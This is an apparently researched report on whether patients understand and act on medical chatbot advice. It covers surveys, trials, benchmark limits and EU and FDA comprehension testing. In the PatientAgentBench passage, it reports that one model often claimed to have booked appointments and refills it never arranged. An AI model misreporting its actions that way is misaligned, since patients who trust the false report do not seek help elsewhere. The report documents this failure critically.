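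In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025, 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in that time (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which seems too high, because only 25% of adults had used AI for health at all, and 14% of that group would be about 9 million people.

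Some of the skipped visits would have been unnecessary. In the same survey, 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though patients who skip a test rarely find out whether they needed it. In addition, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier.

### Four weeks of diaries

Surveys reduce a series of decisions to a single answer. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. All had a current health problem, expected several medical visits that month and had used language models before. They chose their own chatbots, most often Doubao and DeepSeek, and kept an online diary of what they asked, how much they trusted the answer and whether it affected their decisions. If they also saw a clinician, they described how they handled any disagreement between the clinician and the chatbot.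 The researchers did not correct any of the chatbots' answers. They interviewed every patient at the end.

Of the 587 diary entries, 478 described consulting only a language model, 80 both a model and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician. Patients followed some advice immediately, checked some of it and could not use the rest.

| Patient's situation | What the chatbot said | What the patient did |
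|---|---|---|
| Inflamed ear | Two chatbots called it serious and recommended an ear examination | Decided immediately to go to hospital |
| Doctor had recommended light and ozone therapy for vaginitis | One seven-day round is enough, and more could damage the tissue | Limited herself to one round, then confirmed this with the doctor |
| Watching for changes related to an ovarian cyst | Harmless changes last one or two days, while worrying ones last more than three and come with abdominal pain | Judged her own symptoms harmless |
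| Dizziness after surgery | Listed many possible causes, such as anaemia | Could not tell which applied to her |

The dizzy patient understood the list but could not use it, much like the Oxford participants who had to choose among a chatbot's suggestions. Her doctor named a cause and told her to sit for three minutes before standing up. The patient with the cyst had advice that was easy to follow because it was a rule with a time limit that she could apply by herself. The diary doesn't show whether the rule was medically sound or fitted her case.

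Another patient's doctor told her to schedule surgery that same day or lose the hospital bed. She wanted to think it over first and discuss it with the chatbot and her family. Cao and colleagues present this as a patient taking more control of her care, which it may have been, but it could also have been a risky delay.

These patients were unusually keen users. Their average age was 25, 21 were women and all but one had a degree. They earned $1.50 for each diary entry but nothing for days when they consulted nobody, which rewarded them for asking. The researchers excluded ten people whose entries were too short or irrelevant. The study probably missed people who ask a chatbot one question and forget the answer.

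Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, found similar habits in interviews with 48 Chinese adults, who used AI to judge how serious a problem was, look after themselves in the meantime and prepare for appointments. In a survey of 546 people in January 2026, those who rated AI's explanations more highly reported participating more actively in consultations. But the survey included only people who had seen a clinician in the past six months, so it excluded anyone who had avoided doctors altogether because of a chatbot's advice.

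### Trials that measured behaviour

A trial can show whether a chatbot changes what people do by comparing people who have access to it with similar people who don't. The clearest result so far concerns vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomised 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province between January and May 2024. In half of the classes, parents of unvaccinated girls could use a large language model chatbot for two weeks. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

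| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to vaccinate their daughter | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked a vaccination | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Daughter received the vaccine | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The chatbot made no significant difference to parents' willingness to vaccinate, but about four times as many parents booked or obtained a vaccination. It apparently helped already willing parents take the next step, in sessions that typically lasted about three minutes. But most willing parents in the chatbot group had not booked after two weeks. Families in most of China pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 or more per dose.

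The trial shows that a chatbot can lead people to act, but a simple reminder with a booking link, without any conversation, might have worked as well. The results also rely on parents' own reports, and some bookings may not have led to vaccinations.

Getting patients to change their habits seems harder than getting them to make a single booking. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 hospital patients with weak bones to learn from either a language-model chatbot or nurses with a handbook. The 88 patients in the analysis were about 70 years old on average, and only three had been to college, so they resembled the people most chatbot studies miss. Before discharge, the chatbot group scored a median of 80 on a knowledge test, and the nurse-taught group scored 75.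 The chatbot group's score may overstate what they learned, because the chatbot included practice questions similar to those on the test.

The researchers phoned the patients one, three and six months after discharge. The two groups did not differ significantly in exercise, time in the sun or overall adherence to the advice. Use of calcium supplements changed more favourably over time in the chatbot group, but patients reported this themselves. With the chatbot, nurses spent a median of 5 minutes educating each patient instead of 23. The nurses reviewed its answers every day and stepped in when necessary, so patients did not depend on the chatbot alone.

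*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials and found a medium-sized benefit (a standardised difference of 0.69), but results varied so much between trials that the average means little. All of the programs sent medication reminders, and some also offered coaching or a way to ask questions. The review's descriptions of the programs do not mention large language models, so the results are weak evidence about whether people follow advice from ChatGPT.

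The largest of these trials, with 4,640 American heart patients, tested a program that messaged patients who were at least seven days late refilling a prescription. Over a year, patients had enough medicine for 63.0% of days with the program and 60.6% without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A WhatsApp service in Pakistan had a much larger effect, with 83 of 220 patients taking their blood pressure tablets as prescribed, compared with 2 of 219 in the control group. That service also gave patients access to a doctor at any hour, so the software may not account for most of the effect.

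Colonoscopy preparation would be a good test of whether people follow instructions, because the doctor can see whether the bowel is clean. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, a protocol from October 2025, cites research in which preparation was inadequate in 6.8% to 33% of procedures, partly because patients misunderstood the instructions. It describes a plan to test a ChatGPT-based chatbot, but results do not appear to be available yet. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, from August 2026, tested models including GPT-5.1, but each model played both the coach and the patient, so no real patients followed the advice.

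### Do patients become healthier?

There is almost no evidence on whether advice from a language model improves patients' health. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, a March 2026 review, reports that no clinical trial had yet shown that generative AI improves blood pressure, cholesterol or other outcomes in heart disease. The Pakistani service lowered blood pressure by about 7 points more than usual care did, but it also had doctors on call.

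Even large trials often don't measure whether patients follow a chatbot's advice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomised 2,113 people in China, but both groups used the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o mini. One group first watched short lessons on how to use it. The researchers scored participants' awareness of their health needs from the conversations, and the lessons raised that score from 2.34 to 2.95. The trial could not show whether the chatbot made anyone healthier, because both groups used it.

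Trials can feasibly measure how medical AI affects patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients in Kenya in 2025, but the model assisted clinicians rather than patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with the model and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which patients use a chatbot themselves after heart bypass surgery.

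### Why people don't act on advice they understand

People who ask a chatbot because they can't get care are also the least able to follow advice to seek it. In the survey by Raynes and Maese, 32% of recent users with household incomes under $24,000 had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for asking AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

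Patients can be short of time as well as money. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. For her, following cautious advice means spending hours away from work.

Fear and embarrassment also keep people from seeing a doctor. Pew Research Center found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. These people may welcome the answer but still avoid the examination it recommends. A chatbot can sometimes help. One young woman in the Chinese diary study feared that doctors would see her gynaecological problem as a sign of reckless behaviour, but went for a check-up after Doubao encouraged her.

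Other patients in that study had reasons to doubt the advice. One complained that the chatbot forgot what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. Another wanted to know how to look after herself at home, but the chatbot kept telling her to see a doctor. Patients felt more confident about following a doctor's advice when the chatbot agreed with it. If the two disagreed, patients had to decide which to believe, usually without the knowledge to judge.

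Distrust alone doesn't stop people from using the advice. Among recent users in the survey by Raynes and Maese, about a third trusted AI's health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly, but 14% had skipped a doctor's visit because of it, so at least some of those who skipped a visit did not fully trust the information.

### When a clear answer is wrong

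Distrust protects patients from bad advice only if they distrust it more than good advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which the journal NEJM AI later published. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. In the main experiment, 96 lay people imagined being the patient and each read ten questions with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, without knowing which.

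| Mean rating out of 5 | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People found GPT-3's less accurate answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them as the doctors'. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in their scores on a readability formula, so the formula did not measure whatever made GPT-3's seem clearer. In a further experiment with 100 people, telling them the answers came from AI rather than a doctor did not significantly change their trust in the inaccurate answers.

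Shekar and colleagues describe this as a tendency to follow potentially harmful advice, which is a stronger claim than their data support. An answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of these answers may have been only incomplete. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, because some were hurried posts full of typing errors. People also risk nothing by saying they would follow advice in an imagined case. In the Berlin trial, most people kept their original choice of care even after reading the advice.

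The finding that lay people can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones is still plausible, because recognising a medical error usually takes medical knowledge. If the man with black stools reads "This is just your iron tablets, so there's no need to worry", there are no difficult words to make him hesitate, whereas the clinical version might have confused him enough to phone someone.

Clearer wording is therefore worthwhile only if the advice is good enough. Suppose that it persuades the same extra share of patients to follow right and wrong answers alike. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, clearer wording does more good than harm as long as

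harm from following a wrong answer ÷ benefit from following a right one < *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

At 95% accuracy, clearer answers would make things worse only if a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 56%, the average for models choosing the level of care in the Oxford study, that limit falls to about 1.3 times. Whether a chatbot exceeds it depends on the kind of mistake it makes. An unnecessary appointment for a cold may waste a patient's afternoon, but a patient with a bleeding stomach could die if he follows a clear and friendly instruction to stay at home.

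## Do current medical AI evaluations detect answers that patients cannot use?

Developers who release new models every few months need a quick way to check that answers are both correct and clear. Most medical tests of language models involve no patients. Researchers instead use exam questions, clinician ratings, scoring rubrics or patients simulated by language models. These methods find many wrong answers and some badly written ones, but none shows whether a real patient would understand an answer and act on it.

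### Exam questions

MedQA, a widely used test, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in precise medical language and supplies the facts needed to answer it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on 100 of these questions. ChatGPT-5 answered 91% correctly, Claude 4.1 Opus 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%.

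These scores depend on how exams present a problem. When the researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the scores fell to 26%, 20% and 13%. Patients give hints too, such as "I'm sure it's only my iron tablets", though seldom so bluntly. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the list of options also lowered models' accuracy, by 10 to 26 percentage points.

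Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores predict how well people do with a chatbot. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They compared each model's exam score on a scenario's topic with the results of the participants who had used that model for that scenario. The model's exam score was higher than the participants' score for choosing care in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for naming conditions in all 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

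Part of this gap comes from the exams and the models rather than the users. Licensing exams test what a doctor should know about a disease, not whether a patient should call an ambulance, and the models themselves often chose the wrong level of care. More seriously, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the human results, so a developer could not have used them to predict which scenarios would go badly. With only ten scenarios per model, though, the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship.

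### What clinicians and lay readers notice

Clinicians can assess free-text answers, which cannot be scored with an exam key, and they notice errors and missing warnings that a patient would miss. They are less reliable at judging what a patient will find difficult. To test this, Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models for concise answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every answer without knowing which model had written it.

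| Mean rating out of 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Actionability (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete, while lay people rated them the most actionable but the hardest to understand. Among ChatGPT's 30 answers, those that physicians rated as more complete or more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Understandability correlated at −0.38 with completeness and −0.37 with accuracy, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

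That is modest evidence. A correlation of −0.38 means that differences in completeness account for about 14% of the variation in ease of understanding. The pattern did not appear for Claude or Gemini, and about two of the study's 45 correlations between lay and physician ratings would look significant by chance. The lay group was also very small and unusual, with an average age of about 25 and only university students or graduates. They rated how easy the answers were to understand but did not take a comprehension test.

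The result is still plausible, because a fuller answer gives the reader more to work through. If young graduates notice the extra effort, people with limited health literacy may well find it a bigger obstacle. An evaluation based only on physicians' judgments would rank ChatGPT first without detecting that effort. ChatGPT might still be the right choice, since the lay readers also found its advice the most practical.

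### Scoring an answer with a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with physician-written criteria for judging the model's next reply. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the method and use it to test DR. INFO, a medical assistant that their own company makes. Every criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality. Communication quality covers whether an answer is well structured, suitably technical and "easy to understand for the intended user".

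Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful content or serious omissions. The score is

Score = (points for all criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

and a negative result counts as zero. In one example, a user asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. DR. INFO recommended fluids, which earned 7 points. It gave no specific dose of clotting factor, so it missed 8 points, and it did not tell the user to call for emergency help, which cost it another 10 points and a penalty of 10. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the answer scores zero. To earn the 10 points for emergency help, the instruction had to come in the first sentence or two, so a rubric can detect important advice that a model has buried.

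Physicians would need a very long time to score thousands of answers, so a language model usually scores them instead. The model receives the conversation, the answer and a criterion, and judges whether the answer meets that criterion. A program then adds up the points. An invented rubric for the man with black stools shows what this method can miss.

| Invented criterion | Axis | Points | Clinical version | Plain version |
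|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends emergency department assessment | Accuracy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| States when to call an ambulance | Completeness | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warns against stopping apixaban without medical advice | Completeness | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Uses language that a lay reader can easily understand | Communication quality | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 30 | 25 (83%) | 30 (100%) |

The clinical version scores 83%, although the man might read it and still wait until Monday. It earns full marks for recommending the emergency department because the judge recognizes "prompt ED assessment is indicated" as that recommendation. If the man doesn't understand the phrase, the whole answer is useless to him but loses only the 5 points for communication.

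A better rubric could require the answer to tell him in everyday words to go to hospital now. But the physician who writes the criterion and the model that applies it can only estimate whether he would find the words easy, because neither has any record of what a 71-year-old reader took the answer to mean. These estimates are most likely to be wrong for familiar words. A judge could reasonably mark "this side effect is rare" as easy to understand, even though lay people tend to overestimate how common a "rare" side effect is.

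On the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, DR. INFO scored 0.75 for communication, its best result on any axis. It earned about three quarters of the available points, but the score doesn't measure how many patients would understand its answers.

### Can a model judge replace a clinician?

Models judge answers fairly well when physicians have specified exactly what to look for. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares Gemma-4-31B with physicians on 29,511 judgements about whether a HealthBench answer met a particular criterion. On F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's.

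The choice of judge still affects the result. *MeditronFO* reports a score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that is 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's own figure on criteria that physicians had agreed on, but higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark. The paper therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them all.

LLM judges do much worse when they have to work out what an answer should have included. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini to find incomplete answers to patients' questions. The judges used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question. The probability that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Clinicians using these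 scores to decide which answers to review would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time and named entirely different omissions 30.2% of the time. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Most of the judges' false alarms concerned details that clinicians considered non-essential. In about half to three quarters of the cases the judges missed, they did not mention the clinician's concern at all.

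The study also has some circularity. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also classified whether the reasons matched, and for the HealthBench answers GPT-4.1 applied the clinicians' criteria to produce the "clinician" verdicts. DeLucia and colleagues left out the combination where this mattered most, in which judges used those same criteria and appeared to do very well. The judges did no better on a second dataset, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, than on HealthBench, so the circularity probably does not explain their poor performance.

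Unnecessary demands for completeness waste reviewers' time and can also make answers harder for patients to use. A developer who revises answers until they pass a model judge's review may keep adding minor cautions without including the warning a clinician would want. The longer answer would score higher, but the patient would have to search through more text to find the instruction.

### Simulated patients in the Oxford study

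Simulated patients can test whether a chatbot obtains the facts it needs, which a single answer cannot show. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the participants. Each simulated patient received a scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran every combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, 300 conversations in all.

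| Correct answers | Real participants with a chatbot | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |

The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people differ in what they mention, believe and are willing to do, and a test with such uniform patients would miss a problem that affects one person in five.

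The simulations also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. If simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 3 points better at choosing care with GPT-4o or Llama 3, and about 2 points better with Command R+. The uncertainty in these figures was large. Simulated and real performance at naming conditions were unrelated.

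One likely reason is that the simulated patients had little trouble following the advice. They chose the right care 57.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models working alone, as one would expect if the simulated patients mostly copied the chatbot's recommendation. A language model playing a student with a headache can still interpret "subarachnoid haemorrhage". To make it misunderstand, a researcher has to decide in advance which misunderstandings patients have, but the evaluation needs to discover them.

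However, the Oxford researchers simply told a model to act as a patient, without trying to reproduce different levels of education or temperaments. Several newer benchmarks are designed to reflect these differences.

### More realistic conversations

Mohamed and colleagues turned 1,387 exam-style cases into conversations and tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had to ask for the facts instead of receiving them all at once, their diagnostic accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points. Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 difficult cases and averaged 48%, compared with 27% for five of the models, so the models could evidently have obtained more of the necessary information by asking better questions.

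Accuracy also varied with how the simulated patient talked, even when the medical facts stayed the same. It was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated. An ordinary exam cannot detect this disadvantage.

*MedRoundsQA* scores a one-line diagnosis, not advice. Of 943 wrong answers the researchers examined, 40% were vague or non-committal, such as naming two possible diseases. "It could be either of these, so see a doctor today" might be good advice for a patient, but it would be marked wrong on this test.

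*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon benchmark published in July, comes closer to testing action. A chatbot talks to a simulated patient and can use 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then score the conversation on six dimensions and check the record to see whether the chatbot made the booking. This check showed that Qwen3-Next-80B often reported appointments and refills it had never arranged, which is dangerous because a patient who believes such a report has no reason to seek help elsewhere.

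The ten models differed most in triage. Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 88% of the 1,200 scenarios and the weakest models in 32%, often failing because they carried out a routine request without asking about symptoms. By contrast, six models passed almost every conversation on conversational quality. The criteria for that dimension are sensible. They penalise burying important information in unnecessary detail, and the top score requires explaining medical terms where readers need it.

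Near-perfect scores could mean that the best models now communicate well, or that the test cannot detect the remaining problems. Clinicians checked the scores and were within one point of them in 93% of cases, but no lay people checked them. Agreement within one point is easy to reach on a five-point scale, where a judge that always gave a 4 would agree with every clinician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. The researchers made the check harder by including conversations with very high and very low scores.

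Conversational quality has a weight of 0.9 out of 8.3 in the overall score. A chatbot with the lowest mark for it and full marks for everything else would score

5 − (4 × 0.9 ÷ 8.3) ≈ 4.57

which is higher than the best model's actual 4.25. In practice, an incomprehensible chatbot would probably lose points for helpfulness as well, and Vatanparvar and colleagues advise readers to inspect each dimension separately. Still, anyone who compares only the overall scores could overlook very poor communication.

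The simulated patients are another limitation. Clinicians rated the conversations as highly realistic, at 4.78 out of 5, but noticed that some patients used phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". Only 6% of scenarios involved the "confused" personality, the one with low health literacy, although limited health literacy is far more common among real patients.

Some patients understand advice but have an unspoken reason not to follow it. Han, Chan and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients for *MedConceal* who hide a fear, a misconception or a worry about money until the clinician draws it out. In conversations of about eight turns, 159 human clinicians drew out 56% of the hidden concerns, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.2. The clinicians were also best at resolving the main concern.

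This covers a cause of inaction that most benchmarks ignore. However, a formula decides when the simulated patient opens up, based on features such as empathy and invitations to share concerns, and real patients may be less predictable. Drawing out a concern also doesn't show that the model can identify it. In conversations of up to 20 turns, the small model Qwen-3.5-9B brought out 93% of the concerns but included only 6% of them in its written findings.

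### The case for testing without patients

The strongest argument for these benchmarks is speed. The models in the Oxford study were obsolete by the time it appeared in 2026, whereas Amazon's researchers could run 12,000 conversations with ten recent models and can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. Developers can test every model on the same scenarios and see whether an update has made triage worse. The scenarios can include strokes and suicidal patients without putting anyone at risk. New scenarios are also easy to generate, which makes it harder for models to do well by memorising a published test.

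Mohamed and colleagues describe such benchmarks as a stage of testing before costly studies with people. That seems right, because bad results are more informative than good ones. A chatbot that fails to ask a cooperative simulated patient about symptoms is unlikely to do better with a frightened real one, so there is little point in recruiting people to test it. But a chatbot that passes may still give answers that patients misread.

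Studies with people can also be faster and cheaper than the comparison suggests. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, not counting staff and other costs. Most of the delay came afterwards, during analysis, writing and peer review, and a company testing its own chatbot before release would not have to wait for publication.

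## How could an evaluation measure comprehension and action directly?

When a company tests its chatbot on people, asking whether they understood the answers is easy, but their own ratings are a poor substitute for a comprehension test. Medicines regulators have asked drug companies for stronger evidence for about twenty years, and much of what they ask for would also suit chatbot testing.

### Six ways to test a reader

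| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Common misreadings, in very large samples | Lucky guesses, and misreadings that nobody listed as an option | Very low, because software scores it |
| Open questions | Misreadings the researchers did not foresee | Things people understood but did not bother to write down | Two trained scorers |
| Teach-back | Gaps that appear when people explain their plan aloud | Errors behind a word-for-word repetition | An interviewer for every person |
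| Delayed recall | Advice that people forget before they need it | Whether they would simply reopen the chat | A second contact, and more dropouts |
| Choosing a disposition | Advice that does not change the decision | Right choices made for the wrong reason | Low |
| Carrying out the instruction | Mistakes in counting, measuring, timing or finding a service | Anything too dangerous to rehearse | Materials, an observer and time |

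Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores. Readers of the original texts in Google's trial got 44.3% of the five-option questions right. If everyone who didn't know the answer picked at random, the share who did know was

(44.3 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) ≈ 30%

Multiple-choice options can also give the answer away. In *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the US Food and Drug Administration warns companies not to offer "talk to a doctor" as a choice when that is the correct answer, because people who don't know the answer pick it as the sensible thing to do. This matters even more for chatbots, since so many of their answers recommend seeing a doctor. A man who skipped everything the chatbot said about his black stools could still choose "see a doctor" from a menu, and only asking him how soon he should go would reveal that he hadn't read it.

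In teach-back, the interviewer normally corrects a patient's misunderstandings, so any attempt after a correction partly measures the interviewer's teaching. An evaluation should therefore score the first attempt, and it can report the number of corrections a patient needs as a second result. Holderried and colleagues suggest adding teach-back to plain-language letters but did not test it.

Delayed recall is worth measuring because patients quickly forget discharge instructions without reinforcement, according to earlier research cited by Holderried and colleagues. But a patient at home can usually reopen the chat, so a fairer test would let people reopen it the next day and time how long they take to find the warning signs.

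Asking people to carry out an instruction reveals mistakes that talking about it can hide. For example, some patients recited a dose correctly and then counted out the wrong number of pills. In *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats*, Tong (2021) asked consumers to plan a dosing schedule from a label. A chatbot's advice to go to hospital is harder to rehearse, but an interviewer can give someone a list of local services and their opening hours and ask which one they would go to.

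### When open questions work

Guidroz and colleagues at Google tried open questions in their pilot studies, but many of the typed answers were too brief to show whether people had understood. This was possibly because users of the survey platform had a financial reason to hurry. The researchers switched to multiple choice for the main trial. They also shortened the texts, since long ones seemed to turn the task into a search for the right sentence.

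The Tübingen study used open questions successfully. Two clinicians, who did not know which letter a participant had read, independently marked each point as fully stated, partly stated or missing. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.97:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With the mix of marks in this study, the two clinicians would agree about 34% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.97 means they gave the same mark in roughly 98% of cases.

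The Tübingen team may have succeeded where the other failed because its participants were trained patient actors rather than anonymous survey takers, and because the researchers had written down in advance what counted as a full answer for every point. Open questions probably need both participants with a reason to make an effort and scorers with clear rules. An interviewer can encourage that effort by asking "Can you tell me more?" The FDA adds that an interviewer makes people with low literacy less likely to fail because they couldn't read the question, although a careless one may lead them to the answer.

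Even when scorers agree almost perfectly, a list of preset points can miss misconceptions, as Holderried and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who writes "go to hospital" would get full marks for that point even if he also believed he should throw away his apixaban first. Scorers should therefore record wrong beliefs separately.

### How European regulators test a leaflet

European law requires medicine leaflets to be clear enough for people to "act appropriately" and to reflect consultation with patients. The rule covers medicines approved since 30 October 2005. Under the European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006), a company must show that people can find the relevant information, interpret it and describe what they would do.

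The Commission's later readability guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025) has reissued, describes one way to do this. An interviewer meets at least 20 people one at a time, for no more than 45 minutes each. The group should include people who find written information difficult, but no doctors, nurses or pharmacists. Each person gets the leaflet as it will appear in the box and usually 12 to 15 questions, worded differently from the leaflet so nobody can answer by matching words. The company tests ten people, revises the leaflet and repeats this until a group of ten does well, then tests ten more on the same version.

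To pass, 90% of participants must find the information and 90% of those must understand it:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

In practice, 16 of the 20 must find the information, answer correctly and act appropriately. The 16 can differ between questions, but every question has to pass, so good results on storage cannot make up for bad ones on overdose. Kim Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, explains the standard to colleagues as "Understanding means acting properly" in the slides *User test*.

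Twenty participants are enough to show that a sentence is confusing, but too few to measure what share of users it confuses. If only 65% of all users could find and understand a piece of information, there would still be about a 12% chance that 16 or more of 20 participants would succeed. The Commission calls user testing a development tool, and the main strength of such testing is that the document can be revised between rounds. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) describes the same approach for a public summary of why regulators approved a medicine, which 40 people tested in four rounds of ten.

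### The American sequence for non-prescription drugs

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription may have to show that people can use it safely without a doctor's guidance. The FDA divides this testing into separate studies, and each has a close equivalent for a chatbot.

| Study | What it tests | Equivalent for the man with black stools |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Whether people understand the main messages | Can he say where to go, how soon and why? |
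| Self-selection | Whether they apply the label correctly to their own health | Does he realise that the warning about blood thinners means him? |
| Actual use | Whether they use the drug correctly | Does he go to hospital? |

The FDA distinguishes between understanding a drug's label, deciding whether the drug is appropriate for oneself (self-selection), and using it correctly. It tells companies that label comprehension data do not predict how consumers will behave, and that a correct self-selection decision does not show that someone will use the drug correctly.

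For a comprehension study, the company sets a target in advance for each main message, which should reflect how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The company meets the target only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers lies above it. This is much stricter than the European pass mark. If the target were 80% and the study had only 20 participants, all 20 would have to answer correctly. The FDA also wants enough participants with low literacy to analyse them separately, and wants them identified with a reading test because education level is not a reliable measure of literacy.

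The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) shows why the choice of headline figure matters. It sorts participants by whether the drug suits them and whether they choose to take it. The same classification works for a chatbot. In an invented example where 200 people ask about dark stools and 20 of them need emergency care, it would sort all 200 by whether they need that care and whether they decide to seek it.

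| | Needs emergency care | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the emergency department | 8 | 9 |
| Stays at home or waits | 12 | 171 |

Of the 200 people, 179 (89.5%) chose correctly, but 12 of the 20 who needed emergency care did not go. The FDA lets companies choose among several such percentages, depending on which mistake is most worrying, as long as they decide before the study starts.

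### What fits a chatbot, and what the law requires

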